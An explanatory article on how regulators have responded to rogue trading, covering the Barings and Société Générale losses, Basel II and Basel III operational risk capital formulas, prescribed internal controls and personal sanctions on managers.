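# Regulatory responses to rogue trading, from Basel operational risk capital to senior manager accountability

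## How rogue trading happens and what regulators can do about it

Rogue trading is unauthorised trading that the trader hides by falsifying records or evading controls. It mainly affects banks and securities firms, because they let individual employees trade with the firm's own money in markets where prices change by the minute. Even if the trader takes nothing, the firm loses money when positions it does not know about fall in value. Since the British bank Barings collapsed in February 1995, regulators have made banks hold capital against such losses, told them which controls to run over their traders, and threatened the individuals in charge with sanctions.

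### Positions, limits and false trades

A position is whatever a trader has bought or sold and not yet closed out. A trader who has bought is "long" and gains when the price rises, while one who has sold something they do not yet own is "short" and gains when it falls. Many desks trade derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else. One common derivative is the future, an agreement to buy or sell at a set price on a later date. To open a future on an exchange, a trader deposits only a fraction of the contract's value, known as margin, so a small sum can support a very large exposure. The exchange then collects more cash each day the position loses money.

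Banks cap that exposure with limits, and a limit often applies to the net position, meaning purchases minus sales. A trader may hold very large purchases if equally large sales offset them, since a price move that hurts one side helps the other. Netting is sensible, and it also gives a dishonest trader a place to hide. Suppose a trader buys 1,000 units at £100 without permission, then records a sale of 1,000 units at £100 to a customer who does not exist. The books show a net position of zero, inside any limit. The price drops to £90. The real purchase has lost £10,000, the invented sale shows a gain of £10,000, and the desk reports a result of nil. Write R for the quantity the trader really holds, F for the quantity they have invented (negative for a sale) and Δp for the change in price:

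True result = R × Δp

Reported result = (R + F) × Δp

If a trader offsets a real purchase with a false sale of the same size, the reported result is zero whatever the price does. A trader who also invents a favourable price for the false sale can report a profit.

To catch this, banks separate the front office, which trades, from the back office, which confirms, settles and records the trades. The back office asks the other party to confirm each trade, but an invented customer cannot reply, and no money arrives on settlement day. The exchange also keeps demanding margin on the real position, so cash leaves the bank even though the desk's records show nothing at risk. Other staff, independent of the desk, should calculate its profit and loss each day and compare its positions with its limits. A rogue trader has to get past all of these checks, for instance by controlling the back office, forging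 confirmations, or cancelling a false trade before anyone checks it and entering a new one. Closing the real position would reveal the loss, so the trader has a reason to enlarge the position instead and hope that the market turns.

Nick Leeson, who brought down Barings, was both head trader and head of the back office at its futures subsidiary in Singapore. His superiors had authorised him to exploit small price differences between the Singapore and Osaka exchanges, which they considered low-risk. Instead, he bet on the direction of Japanese shares and bonds, using account number 88888, which he hid from London, as The Herald reported. According to the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995), the hidden losses had passed £200 million by the end of 1994, when the group's draft accounts showed a pre-tax profit of £102 million and its recorded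 capital was about £350 million. Eight weeks later the losses had reached £827 million. Closing out the positions took the total to £927 million, more than two and a half times the bank's capital. A quarter of the eventual loss came on a single day.

### The terms regulators use

Regulators class a loss like Leeson's by its cause, so they treat it as operational risk, even though it looks like market risk, the danger that prices move against a bank. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where central banks and bank supervisors agree common rules for banks, defines operational risk in *Definitions and application* as the risk of loss from failed internal processes, people or systems, or from external events. The definition includes legal risk but excludes bad strategy and damage to reputation.

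The Committee divides operational losses into seven types. One of these, internal fraud, covers fraud involving at least one insider. *The Taxonomy of Operational Risk* (Moosa, 2007) gives examples of internal fraud that include unauthorised and unreported transactions and the deliberate mispricing of positions, so most rogue trading falls into this type.

Banks organise their defences against operational risk in three lines. Business managers own the risk, a separate risk and compliance function checks them, and internal audit checks both. The Basel Committee's *Operational risk* (2026), part of a set of guidelines published for comment that February, sets out each line's duties. Business managers identify their risks, set up controls and report losses and control failures. The risk function forms its own view of whether those controls work, and must be able to show evidence that it has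 challenged the business. Internal auditors review the whole arrangement, including whether the risk function is independent.

The Basel Committee counts operations and finance staff as part of the business unit, so the back office normally sits with the traders in the first line of defence, and the separation between the two has to be maintained within that line. A bank can have a risk department and an audit department and still leave a trader in charge of processing his own trades, as Barings did.

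### Pricing the risk through capital

A capital requirement is the minimum amount of a bank's funding that must come from shareholders' money and similar loss-absorbing funds. Shareholders want a higher return than depositors do, so bankers regard capital as expensive. If a regulator demands more capital from banks with more operational risk, managers have a reason to spend money on controls to lower the requirement. Better controls then expose a rogue trader earlier. Even if the requirement changes no one's behaviour, capital absorbs losses, so shareholders bear them before depositors do.

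The incentive is most likely to fail because the risk is hard to measure. A capital charge rewards good controls only if it falls when controls improve, which requires telling a well-run bank from a lucky one. Moosa reports the Committee's finding that internal fraud is rare but very costly, on trading desks as elsewhere. A bank may go decades without a case, so its loss record is a poor guide to its risk. A formula based on that record, or on the bank's size, therefore gives managers little reason to improve controls.

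Capital is also a weak cushion against rogue trading because a bank calculates it from its own accounts, which a rogue trader falsifies. Barings recorded capital of £350 million at the end of 1994, but that figure left out more than £200 million in losses, so the true amount was below £150 million. The Reserve Bank of Australia thought that Barings might have survived if someone had discovered the position then. By late February, Barings had sent its Singapore subsidiary funds equal to twice the group's capital. A capital requirement that covered the final loss would have been nearly three times what the bank held, and no regulator would set one that high for a single desk supposedly doing low-risk business.

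### Prescribing controls

A regulator can instead take the more direct approach of telling banks which checks to run. The bank is supposed to install the checks and staff to carry them out, so that a false trade or an unexplained payment raises an alarm and a manager with authority over the trader closes the position while the loss is still small.

The main concern is that banks may fail to act on warnings. Barings had many, which Kenneth Clarke, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, described when he presented the official inquiry to Parliament in July 1995 (Hansard, 1995). The bank's internal auditors had recommended in 1994 that Leeson give up control of the back office, but Barings did not act on this. London sent money to Singapore without matching the requests to known trading positions. Managers believed they were lending more than £300 million to clients, from whom they held about £31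 million in collateral, yet the credit committee never formally reviewed the advances. Some information about the hidden account was available in London, but nobody there analysed it.

The Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995) blamed a failure of controls "of the most basic kind", as quoted in The Independent. The Reserve Bank of Australia found it puzzling that experienced bankers had ignored so much. It attributed this partly to the business that Leeson was supposed to be doing, which did involve huge matched positions on two exchanges and heavy margin payments, so large volumes and large requests for cash did not look strange. Barings was also reorganising to improve its controls, and the new systems were not yet working.

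This makes prescribed controls hard to supervise. An inspector can confirm that a reconciliation takes place, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone will act on an unwelcome result. Even the external auditor in Singapore, who worked close to the subsidiary, had judged its controls satisfactory.

### Sanctioning people

Capital charges and prescribed controls apply to the firm, but individual managers decide whether to question a star trader. A regulator can try to influence those managers by threatening them with fines, bans or dismissal.

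Harsher penalties for traders probably do little to prevent rogue trading. A trader hiding a large loss already faces ruin if discovered, and a heavier penalty only strengthens the motive to keep hiding it. The case for personal sanctions rests mostly on their effect on managers. An executive who knows in advance that they are responsible for a desk, and that a failure there could end their career, should be more likely to ask where its profits come from, fund a proper back office and make sure audit findings lead to changes.

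The threat of personal penalties works only if the regulator can tie a failure to a person, and this is the weakest part of the case for it. Leeson reported through several lines of management at once, in what Barings called a matrix. According to Hansard, no one in the bank accepted responsibility for his activities throughout 1994. When managers share responsibility, each can say with some truth that the missing check was a colleague's job. The inquiry did conclude that a number of individuals had failed to do their jobs properly, and UK authorities later had several former directors disqualified from running companies. But this came after the event, and the threat of a penalty will not change what managers do beforehand if they do not expect it to be carried out.

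Pay can weaken managers' incentive to challenge a trader's profits. The Reserve Bank of Australia noted that Barings managers at one point acknowledged that Leeson's supposed arbitrage was bringing in over 60 per cent of the revenue of the group's derivatives operations worldwide. In the 1994 draft accounts, the amount set aside for bonuses was as large as the profit. A manager who challenged Leeson's profits would have risked that year's bonus to avoid a sanction that might never come, so a sanction has to be both likely and large to outweigh the incentive to stay quiet.

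Personal sanctions and capital charges can only motivate managers to improve controls. The staff who confirm trades and track cash movements still have to detect rogue trading.

### The Basel guidance of 1994 and 1998

International supervisors started with controls. The Basel Committee published its *Risk management guidelines for derivatives* in July 1994, seven months before Barings collapsed. In the preface, the Committee warned that capital requirements "are not by themselves sufficient" and that banks needed sound risk management of their own. Later in the guidelines, it added that operational risks of this kind are difficult to quantify and suggested that banks think through worst cases instead.

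Much of what the Committee asked for reads like a list of what Barings lacked:

- The board should approve the main policies and state how much risk it will tolerate.
- Staff independent of the traders should measure risk, and pay in control functions should not depend closely on trading profits.
- Managers who supervise a dealing desk, but do not trade themselves, should receive its exposures and its profit and loss at least daily.
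- Senior managers should hear of every breach of a limit, and only authorised staff should approve one.
- A unit independent of the traders should regularly reconcile front-office and back-office records, down to single transactions.
- Internal auditors should check that duties are properly separated, and look harder and more often where they find weaknesses.

The collapse is a poor test of whether such guidance works, because seven months is a short time in which to rebuild a bank's systems. But the industry could not claim that it didn't know what adequate controls looked like, because the Committee had compiled the paper from practices that major international banks already used. Barings' own auditors were pointing to many of the weaknesses in Singapore by August 1994.

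The Basel Committee's 1994 guidance was not binding on banks. The Committee's *Charter* states that it has no supranational authority and that its decisions have no legal force. It depends on its members to put what they agree into national rules. It expects members to implement its "standards" in full, issues "guidelines" to supplement them, and uses "sound practices" mostly to describe what banks already do. The Committee files the 1994 paper under sound practices, the lowest of the three categories, and addressed it to supervisors, who "may wish" to pass it on.

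Some supervisors acted on the paper quickly. In December 1994, after consulting the industry, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority adopted it in full as a guideline for the institutions it authorised, *Risk management guidelines for derivatives* (1994). Luxembourg's supervisor, the IML, included the principles in a circular to all credit institutions, *Rules for the management of risks associated with derivative activities* (1995), four months after Barings failed. In London in July 1995, according to Hansard, the opposition's Gordon Brown was still asking why the government had not required other banks to have controls that would detect excessive exposure daily.

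In September 1998 the Basel Committee's *Framework for Internal Control Systems in Banking Organisations* (1998) extended earlier guidance on particular activities, such as derivatives, to everything a bank does on or off its balance sheet. It drew on recent bank failures and heavy losses. The Committee asked boards and senior managers to take charge of internal controls, separate conflicting duties, and promptly address weaknesses reported by auditors and others. The last request addressed a failure at Barings, where warnings did not lead to action, though supervisors still had to find out whether managers were complying. The Committee admitted that not every bank had put the whole framework into practice. The Basel Committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026) still names the framework as a source for the proposed chapter on corporate governance.

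A bank that neglected this advice did not have to hold more capital than one that followed it. In 1999 supervisors announced that they would start requiring banks to hold capital for operational risk. *Operational Risk*, a chapter of the textbook *Risk Management and Financial Institutions*, records that the head of one major bank called the idea "the dopiest thing I have ever seen". Supervisors responded by listing more than 100 operational losses of over $100 million each, including the loss at Barings.

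## Basel II: making banks hold capital against operational risk

The capital charge for operational risk that bankers ridiculed in 1999 became part of Basel II, the Basel Committee's second international agreement on bank capital. The first agreement, in 1988, set capital requirements for credit risk, the danger that borrowers will not repay. The Committee added requirements for market risk in 1996. Neither set of rules mentioned operational risk, because supervisors assumed that the credit requirement was high enough to cover fraud and error.

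### From proposal to rule

Basel II threatened that spare cover because it let banks with approved models hold less capital against credit risk. A separate charge for operational risk would make up the difference. In *Operational Risk*, the economist Charles Goodhart (2001) called the charge partly a "smoke-screen" for an increase in capital that supervisors wanted anyway. *Basel II Operational Risk Modeling* (Balta and de Fontnouvelle, 2009), a presentation by staff of two US bank supervisors, lists keeping the total capital in the banking system roughly constant as one of Basel II's objectives.

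To set the size of the charge, the Committee asked a fairly small group of large banks how much of their capital they allocated to operational risk. The usual answer was about 20 per cent, though, as Goodhart pointed out, each bank probably defined the risk in its own way. The Committee started from that figure and later cut it to 12 per cent, according to Power (2003) in *The Invention of Operational Risk*.

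Supervisors used past frauds to explain why the charge was necessary. Power thinks it would be wrong to credit Nick Leeson with inspiring it, since the Committee was already reconsidering the 1988 rules. In his account, the people promoting the new category adopted Barings and the 1995 rogue trading loss at the Japanese bank Daiwa as its standard examples, which gave operational risk a history. It was not always clear which past losses belonged in the category. Goodhart reproduces a June 1999 list of 21 major operational losses from the magazine Euromoney. The list attributes four to rogue traders and three to "strategic failure", which the Committee's definition of operational risk excludes.

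American Banker's *In Survey, Basel Tries to Quantify Operational Risk* reported that industry officials "loudly opposed" the charge. Many critics thought that nobody could measure operational risk well enough to set capital against it. Others argued that the charge was unnecessary because a bank takes market risk to earn more but gains nothing from letting employees steal or computers fail, so it already has good reason to limit such losses.

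In *The Return of the Rogue* (2009), Krawiec accepts this argument for routine errors but rejects it for rogue trading. She argues that some conditions that make unauthorised trading more likely may also make traders more profitable. A bank may therefore tolerate more of the risk than is good for the public, and its managers may find it convenient not to know how a successful desk makes its money.

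Goodhart had a different objection. Regulators usually justify bank capital rules by the danger that one failure will set off others, and he saw little such danger in fraud. When Barings collapsed, depositors elsewhere had no reason to think that their bank employed another Leeson. The loss fell on Barings' shareholders, managers and bondholders, who could decide how much protection they wanted. But the case is weak evidence that shareholders can bear such losses alone. Barings lost more than two and a half times its capital, and its depositors escaped loss because the Dutch group ING put in about $1 billion. Goodhart also accepted that the failure of a very large bank could disturb markets more widely.

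The Basel Committee kept negotiating, and in September 2001 it published a working paper, *Regulatory Treatment of Operational Risk*, and gave the industry about a month to comment. It issued the final agreement in 2004. European banks began to apply Basel II in 2007 and 2008, and US regulators started phasing it in on 1 January 2009.

### Two charges based on income

The Basel Committee offered banks three methods, each more sophisticated than the last, and encouraged them to move towards the most advanced. The two simpler methods use gross income, which is roughly what a bank earns from interest, fees and trading before running costs.

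Under the Basic Indicator Approach, a bank averages its gross income over the past three years, leaves out any year in which the figure was zero or negative, and holds 15 per cent of the result:

Capital = 15% × average positive gross income over three years

A bank with gross income of €10 billion, €8 billion and minus €2 billion over three years would average only the two positive years, which gives €9 billion. It would hold 15 per cent of that, or €1.35 billion, as capital.

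Under the Standardised Approach, the bank divides its income among eight business lines and applies a different percentage to each:

| Percentage of gross income | Business lines |
|---|---|
| 18% | Corporate finance; trading and sales; payment and settlement |
| 15% | Commercial banking; agency services |
| 12% | Retail banking; asset management; retail brokerage |

Capital = three-year average of (18% × income from trading and sales + 12% × income from retail banking + the same for the other six lines)

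If the total for a year is negative, the bank counts it as zero. Little evidence supported the differences between business lines. In January 2001 the Committee admitted, in a passage Goodhart quotes, that any analysis of how risky each line was would be "very subjective".

The Committee intended a bank to hold less capital as it moved to a more refined method, but some banks would have had to hold more. A bank that earns €7 billion a year from retail banking and €3 billion from trading needs €1.5 billion of capital under the Basic Indicator Approach and €1.38 billion under the Standardised Approach. If the two incomes were reversed, the Standardised Approach would require €1.62 billion. The bank with the larger trading floor, where a rogue trader could do more damage, would therefore have to hold €120 million more capital if it adopted the more refined method. Krawiec cites research that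 makes the same point.

### Inside an AMA model

Under the third method, the Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA), a bank calculates its capital requirement with its own model, which its supervisor must first approve. US regulators made the AMA compulsory for banking groups with more than $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposures. Krawiec estimates that this rule covered about a dozen groups in 2008.

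The Committee did not prescribe a model. In the rules, set out in the Basel Committee's *Advanced Measurement Approaches* (2019), it set a standard that any model had to meet: the capital must cover the operational losses of a very bad year, one so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. Statisticians call this amount the 99.9th percentile of annual losses. The bank must draw on four inputs:

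- **Internal losses.** The bank needs at least five years of its own loss records, or three when it first adopts the AMA.
- **External losses.** These come from public reports or from pools of data that banks share, and matter most for events that are rare and severe.
- **Scenarios.** Experienced managers and risk specialists estimate how much a plausible disaster would cost.
- **Control factors.** The bank takes account of changes in its business and in the quality of its controls, so that the result reflects more than past losses.

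Lubbe and Snyman, in *The advanced measurement approach for banks*, describe the model they worked on at FirstRand, a South African banking group. It works in six steps:

1. Staff sort losses and scenarios into a grid, with business lines on one side and types of loss on the other. Each cell, such as internal fraud in trading, gets its own model.
2. Modellers estimate frequency, meaning how many losses occur in a year. They normally use the Poisson distribution, which gives the chance of none, one, two or more events when events happen independently at a steady average rate.
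3. They estimate severity, meaning how large each loss is, by fitting a curve to past losses. They often need a separate curve for the largest ones, with a heavy tail, in which huge losses are rare but still likely enough to matter.
4. Experts put a size on each scenario at several levels of probability. Above a chosen threshold, where real losses are scarce, the modellers mix these estimates with the fitted curve. Lubbe and Snyman acknowledge that the weights are subjective.
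5. A computer simulates a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each and adding them up. It repeats this many times. The total that only 0.1 per cent of the simulated years exceed is the capital for that cell.
6. The bank adds up the capital for all the cells.

In symbols, if N is the number of losses in a year and X₁, X₂ and so on are their sizes, the model calculates

S = X₁ + X₂ + … + X_N

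and the capital is the amount K for which the probability that S exceeds K is 0.1 per cent.

Adding up the cells assumes that every part of the bank has its worst year at the same time. The Committee allowed a lower total if a bank could convince its supervisor that this assumption was too pessimistic. It also let AMA banks reduce the requirement by up to 20 per cent to reflect insurance.

Only internal losses and scenarios enter FirstRand's calculation directly. The experts consult external losses and control factors when they write the scenarios. If FirstRand improves its controls, its capital requirement falls only when the experts lower their estimates or when its loss record improves some years later.

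### How the tail decides the answer

An example shows how much depends on the largest losses. Suppose a bank suffers an average of 20 losses a year above €1 million, and that their sizes follow a Pareto distribution, a common choice for heavy tails. The chance that any one of these losses exceeds x million euros is then

P(X > x) = x^(−a)

The number a describes how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. If a is 1, a loss of more than €100 million is one-tenth as likely as a loss of more than €10 million. If a is higher, the fraction is smaller.

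With a heavy tail, a disastrous year usually contains one enormous loss rather than many moderate ones. The chance of a year with losses above x is therefore close to the chance of a single loss above x, which is about 20 × x^(−a). Setting this equal to 0.001, the one-in-a-thousand standard, gives

Capital ≈ €1 million × 20,000^(1/a)

| Value of a | Approximate capital |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | €0.7 billion |
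| 1.25 | €2.8 billion |
| 1 | €20 billion |

The bank's capital requirement depends on a, but the bank cannot estimate a precisely from its own records. Five years of data would contain about 100 losses. The standard error of the usual estimate, a measure of how far it is likely to be from the true value, is about a divided by the square root of the number of losses. If the true value is 1.25, the standard error is 0.125, and about 95 per cent of estimates will fall between roughly 1.0 and 1.5, a range that covers every value in the table. Two equally careful modellers at identical banks could therefore arrive at requirements of €0.7 billion and €20 billion.

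Waiting for more data would not help much. The bank would need about 2,400 losses, or 120 years of records, to bring the estimate within 0.05 of the true value, and its business and controls would be very different by then. Even with that precision, the capital figure could range from about €2.0 billion to €3.8 billion.

The bank has to extrapolate far beyond anything it has seen. If a is 1.25, the largest of 100 losses is typically about €40 million, and the bank has to use it to estimate a loss 70 times as large. The estimate also assumes that the Pareto curve is the right one, which the bank cannot easily check. GlobalCapital's *Operational Risk Measurement and Pricing* describes a set of fraud losses in which one extreme case distorted the whole fitted curve, and warns that statistical tests have little power to show that a particular heavy-tailed curve is wrong. Balta and de Fontnouvelle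 cite work by Dutta and Perry (2006) in which the modellers struggled to get a reasonable capital figure wherever they drew the line between ordinary and large losses.

Some banks responded by capping the influence of their largest losses. Balta and de Fontnouvelle worried that this could reduce capital without good reason. External data bought from a vendor have the opposite fault of overrepresenting large losses, because newspapers and regulators are more likely to report them than small ones. Power also argues that the more a bank relies on pooled data from other banks, the less its capital requirement reflects its own risk, which the AMA was meant to capture.

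The Basel Committee acknowledges in its rules that estimates from loss data may be unreliable for a business with a heavy-tailed loss distribution and few observed losses, and it allows scenarios and control factors to play a larger part there. The capital requirement for rogue trading therefore depends mainly on the judgement of the bank's own staff.

### The loss at Société Générale

The French bank Société Générale seemed well prepared for the AMA. Since 2003 it had recorded operational losses across almost the whole group if they exceeded €10,000, or €25,000 in its investment bank. According to the bank's *2008 Registration Document* (2008), these losses came to €225 million from 2004 to 2007. In 2007 the French Banking Commission reviewed its system for managing operational risk and authorised the bank to use the AMA.

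Throughout that year, one of its traders built up unauthorised positions and hid them with fictitious trades. The bank discovered the positions in January 2008, and closing them cost €4.9 billion, nearly 22 times its recorded losses over the previous four years.

That record gave no reasonable basis for expecting such a loss. In the Pareto example above, a single loss of €4.9 billion should occur about once in 17,000 years if a is 1.5, once in 2,000 years if a is 1.25, and once in 245 years if a is 1. An income-based charge would not have covered the loss either. The Basic Indicator Approach would require €4.9 billion of capital only if a bank's gross income averaged about €33 billion a year, well above what Société Générale earned.

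In the same example, 100 losses give an estimate of 1.25 for a. Adding a fraud loss of €4.9 billion lowers the estimate to 1.14 and raises the capital figure from €2.8 billion to €5.9 billion. The bank would have to hold about twice as much capital after the fraud, when it was presumably watching its traders more closely than ever.

Société Générale survived, unlike Barings, because it was large enough to absorb the loss. The case is better evidence about the supervisors' review than about the AMA's effect over time, since the bank had only just received approval. In a document published in March 2008, after it discovered the fraud, the bank acknowledged that its defences were incomplete. It described its arrangements for unlikely events that could cause large losses as more recent than the rest, with "still progress to be made".

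### Whether a capital charge can deter fraud

The income-based formulas do not account for controls, so a bank that doubles its back office must hold as much capital as before. It can lower the charge only by earning less or by moving into a business line with a lower percentage.

The formulas can also lower a bank's capital requirement when it should rise. Krawiec cites a calculation for National Australia Bank, where traders lost $360 million through unauthorised currency trading. Under the Basic Indicator Approach, the bank's requirement would have fallen steadily from 2001 to 2004 and reached its lowest point in the year the losses came to light. She reports a similar finding for Allied Irish Bank, where trading income grew only slightly while the rogue trader John Rusnak was hiding his losses. Neither income-based method would have reflected the risk.

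If a rogue trader invents profits, the capital charge rises only slightly. Under the Standardised Approach, an extra €30 million of false trading income in one year adds €1.8 million to the charge, too little to prompt any manager to investigate the desk.

The AMA was supposed to solve this problem by taking controls into account. Krawiec doubts it could, because the banks with the worst controls are the least likely to assess them honestly. Barings' managers believed Leeson's trading was low-risk, and they would presumably have told the bank's modellers so. The supervisor would then have had to notice the mistake with less information than the managers had.

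The Committee was also reluctant to give banks direct credit for good controls. According to Power, it feared that scores for internal controls would not be objective, and argued that good controls would lead to lower losses in later years. A bank might see that benefit within a year or two for credit card fraud, but rogue trading is so rare that the executives who pay for better controls may retire before the loss record shows any benefit. Bankers complained that past losses count against a bank even after it has fixed the weakness that caused them.

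Charging a business unit for its losses can also discourage it from reporting them. Power notes that operational departments may hide losses or near misses, or reclassify them as market or credit risk, if reporting them would increase the unit's capital charge. The Committee's rules tried to prevent some of this reclassification by treating operational losses connected with market risk as operational losses, but the bank still has to classify them correctly.

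Goodhart thought the charge might make misconduct more common, because a bank that has to hold more capital is under pressure to earn a higher return on it. He gave no evidence that this happens. More convincingly, he argued that a regulator who wants less fraud should change how banks pay people and leave the capital ratio alone. He endorsed the conclusions of a 1998 paper by Instefjord, Jackson and Perraudin, whose models suggest that heavier fines on dealers may not reduce fraud, because firms respond by monitoring their dealers less. They recommended penalties for managers at several levels, rewards for managers who find control failures, and a looser link between managers' pay and the profits of the dealers they supervise.

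Insurers had the same shortage of data as regulators, though they might have priced controls better because they lose their own money if they misjudge them. One early policy for banks, FIORI, covered fraud by outsiders but not by employees. Krawiec reports that specialised rogue trading policies existed but typically paid no more than about £200 million, and that Société Générale reportedly had none. The bank's ordinary policy covered theft by employees for personal gain, so it probably excluded a trader trying to make profits for the bank.

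Krawiec would have preferred supervisors to require two-week holidays, during which a trader cannot keep up a deception, and to send examiners to desks with fast growth or improbable profits. She also suggests that simple measures, such as the ratio of back-office to front-office staff, might predict operational risk better than a bank's own model. But Société Générale's investment bank increased its middle and back offices from 55 per cent of its workforce in 2002 to 62 per cent by early 2008, so a capital charge based on that ratio would have fallen while the fraud was growing.

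The case for operational risk capital as a cushion against losses is therefore much stronger than the case for it as a deterrent. A cushion doesn't require precise measurement of controls, so Goodhart concluded that supervisors should simply raise the general capital requirement and avoid the extra paperwork.

### What the rules made banks build

Supporters could reply that the paperwork was useful. To use the AMA, a bank had to set up a risk function independent of its business lines, involve its board, report its losses regularly and let auditors review the whole system. It also had to pass the "use test" by showing that it used the model to run the business and had not built it only to satisfy supervisors. In effect, supervisors prescribed controls and offered banks a lower capital requirement for accepting them.

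Lubbe and Snyman write that FirstRand wanted the capital savings, but that the most significant benefit was better risk management. The bank introduced scenarios and external loss data earlier than it had planned, and risk managers in its business units had to work closely with the specialists at head office. Lubbe and Snyman were describing their own project, and they do not report whether losses fell.

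Other evidence suggests that banks reorganised before the rules took effect. Power found that only two of ten major banks had mentioned operational risk in their annual reports before 1998. An early Committee survey found that half the banks had appointed an operational risk manager independent of the business lines. Internal auditors, who had ranked low in most banks, gained influence. Nobody could examine operational losses systematically until banks began recording them consistently, and Basel II gave banks a strong reason to start.

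Banks varied in how seriously they took operational risk modelling. In the Basel Committee's *Observed range of practice in key elements of Advanced Measurement Approaches (AMA)* (2006), supervisors reported that some boards had embraced the work because they expected it to improve the bank. Others appeared to be doing the minimum needed to comply, and many banks did not yet have a complete model. In a 2007 review that Balta and de Fontnouvelle summarise, only two institutions had well-developed models, and about half had a working model that still needed improvement.

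The new departments did not necessarily look for rogue traders. Power found that banks tended to collect easily available data on fairly frequent losses of small or moderate size, because modellers could use such data. According to American Banker, the Committee's own loss survey attributed more than 60 per cent of operational losses at large institutions to retail and commercial banking. A risk manager who followed the data would spend most of the day on card fraud and processing errors. This work is sensible and may have saved banks money, but it is very different from checking whether a star trader's customers exist.

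### Why the Committee abandoned the AMA

In March 2016 the Basel Committee proposed abolishing the AMA. It had reviewed banks' models and concluded that they were too complex and too different from one another. Because banks had so much freedom in modelling, their capital requirements varied for reasons unrelated to risk, and investors and supervisors could not compare them. The Committee thought this had weakened confidence in capital ratios generally.

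The problem was visible before most banks had begun using the AMA. Balta and de Fontnouvelle compare how four large banks divided their economic capital, the amount each bank judged it needed, in 2006. Deutsche Bank assigned 24 per cent to operational risk, JPMorgan Chase 15 per cent, Citigroup 12 per cent and Credit Suisse 11 per cent. The banks had different businesses, which may explain much of the gap. But because the models were so sensitive to assumptions about rare, large losses, outsiders could not reliably tell whether a higher share reflected greater risk or more cautious modelling.

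When the Committee completed its next agreement, Basel III, in December 2017, it gave two more reasons, both drawn from the financial crisis. Some banks had suffered operational losses larger than the capital they held against them. Many of those losses also came from misconduct and inadequate systems and controls, and internal models were poorly suited to predicting such losses. The size of a fine for misleading customers, for example, depends on what courts and regulators decide years later, so it is hard to estimate from a bank's earlier losses.

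In 2001 the Committee hoped that banks would find better ways to measure operational risk if it gave them room to experiment. Fifteen years later it no longer expected this, and it replaced all three Basel II methods with a single formula.

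## Basel III: one formula in place of banks' own models

The formula that replaced banks' own models uses a bank's income and expenses, as an indication of how much business it does, and its losses from operational failures over the past ten years. Under the full formula, a large rogue trading loss raises a bank's capital requirement for a decade. But the Basel Committee let national regulators leave the loss records out. The EU and Australia have done so, the UK will from 2027, and US regulators have proposed to.

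### How the formula works

The Basel Committee's *Standardised approach* begins with the business indicator, which adds up three amounts, each averaged over three years:

- **Interest, leases and dividends:** the gap between interest income and interest expense, up to a cap of 2.25 per cent of interest-earning assets, plus dividend income.
- **Services:** the larger of fee income and fee expense, plus the larger of other operating income and other operating expense.
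- **Financial:** the net result on the positions a bank holds for trading, plus the net result on its other financial positions. A loss counts as if it were a gain of the same size.

Under Basel II, a bad year lowered a bank's gross income and therefore its capital requirement. Basel III corrects this flaw for trading losses, so a bank that loses €2 billion on trading now has the same financial component as one that earns €2 billion.

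The Committee then applies rates that rise with size, in the manner of income tax bands. A bank multiplies the first €1 billion of its business indicator by 12 per cent, the part between €1 billion and €30 billion by 15 per cent, and anything above that by 18 per cent. The total is the business indicator component. For a bank with a business indicator of €20 billion:

Business indicator component = 12% × €1 billion + 15% × €19 billion = €2.97 billion

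Basel III removes Basel II's separate percentages for trading, retail banking and other business lines. Two banks with the same business indicator therefore have the same business indicator component, even if one runs a large trading floor and the other mostly lends to households.

The loss records enter through two further steps:

Loss component = 15 × average annual operational losses over ten years

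Internal loss multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (loss component ÷ business indicator component)^0.8)

Here ln is the natural logarithm and e is about 2.718. If the two components are equal, the expression in brackets equals e and the multiplier is exactly 1. Heavier losses push it above 1, and lighter ones pull it below. The capital requirement is then

Capital = business indicator component × internal loss multiplier

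Banks with a business indicator of €1 billion or less normally use a multiplier of 1 whatever their losses.

### What a rogue trading loss adds

Suppose the bank with the €20 billion business indicator loses an average of €0.2 billion a year to ordinary fraud, errors and lawsuits. Its loss component is €3 billion, almost the same as its business indicator component, so the multiplier is about 1.00. If one of its traders then loses €2 billion, its ten-year average doubles to €0.4 billion a year. The multiplier rises to about 1.25, and the bank needs about €0.7 billion more capital until the loss drops out of the average.

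| Average annual losses over ten years | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.54 | €1.61 billion |
| €0.1 billion | 0.83 | €2.47 billion |
| €0.2 billion | 1.00 | €2.98 billion |
| €0.4 billion (after a €2 billion fraud) | 1.25 | €3.70 billion |
| €0.69 billion (after a €4.9 billion fraud) | 1.49 | €4.42 billion |

The power of 0.8 and the logarithm reduce the effect of very large losses. A fraud the size of Société Générale's would raise this bank's requirement by just under half, whereas it more than doubled the modelled figure in the earlier Pareto example. The formula therefore gives supervisors a steadier number and penalises the bank less for a disastrous loss.

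The penalty is also small next to the fraud. If equity costs the bank eight percentage points a year more than debt, an extra €0.7 billion of capital costs it nearly €60 million a year, or about €0.6 billion over the decade. Managers who did not act on the risk of losing €2 billion are unlikely to act on that. The formula gives them a better reason to reduce everyday losses. If the bank halved its ordinary losses to €0.1 billion a year, managers could see its capital requirement fall a little each year, eventually by about €0.5 billion.

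Banks have limited room to exclude a rogue trading loss from the calculation. Such a loss counts as operational, as it did under Basel II, and a bank can subtract insurance payouts and other recoveries only after receiving the money. If a bank takes over another, its calculation also includes the other bank's past losses.

A bank can ask its supervisor to exclude a loss that no longer reflects its risks. The Committee says such exclusions should be rare, and suggests that a loss stay in the records for at least three years first, unless it came from a business the bank has sold. Supervisors are meant to consider whether the same cause could produce losses elsewhere in the bank, which should make it hard to exclude a fraud loss just by closing the desk where it happened.

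The bigger weakness is that a loss counts only from the date it enters the accounts. The multiplier therefore cannot rise while the fraud is still hidden and growing, when extra capital and attention would be most useful.

### National regulators' choices

The Committee first planned for the rules to take effect on 1 January 2022 and later postponed them by a year. Its members have introduced them at very different speeds. The start dates for Australia and Canada below come from the *Basel III SMA implementation tracker* kept by ORX, an association through which banks share data on operational losses.

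| Jurisdiction | Start of the new formula | Do past losses affect the requirement? |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | January 2023 | No |
| Canada | February 2023 | Yes |
| European Union | January 2025 | No |
| United Kingdom | January 2027 | No |
| United States | Not final in early December 2026 | No, under the March 2026 proposal |

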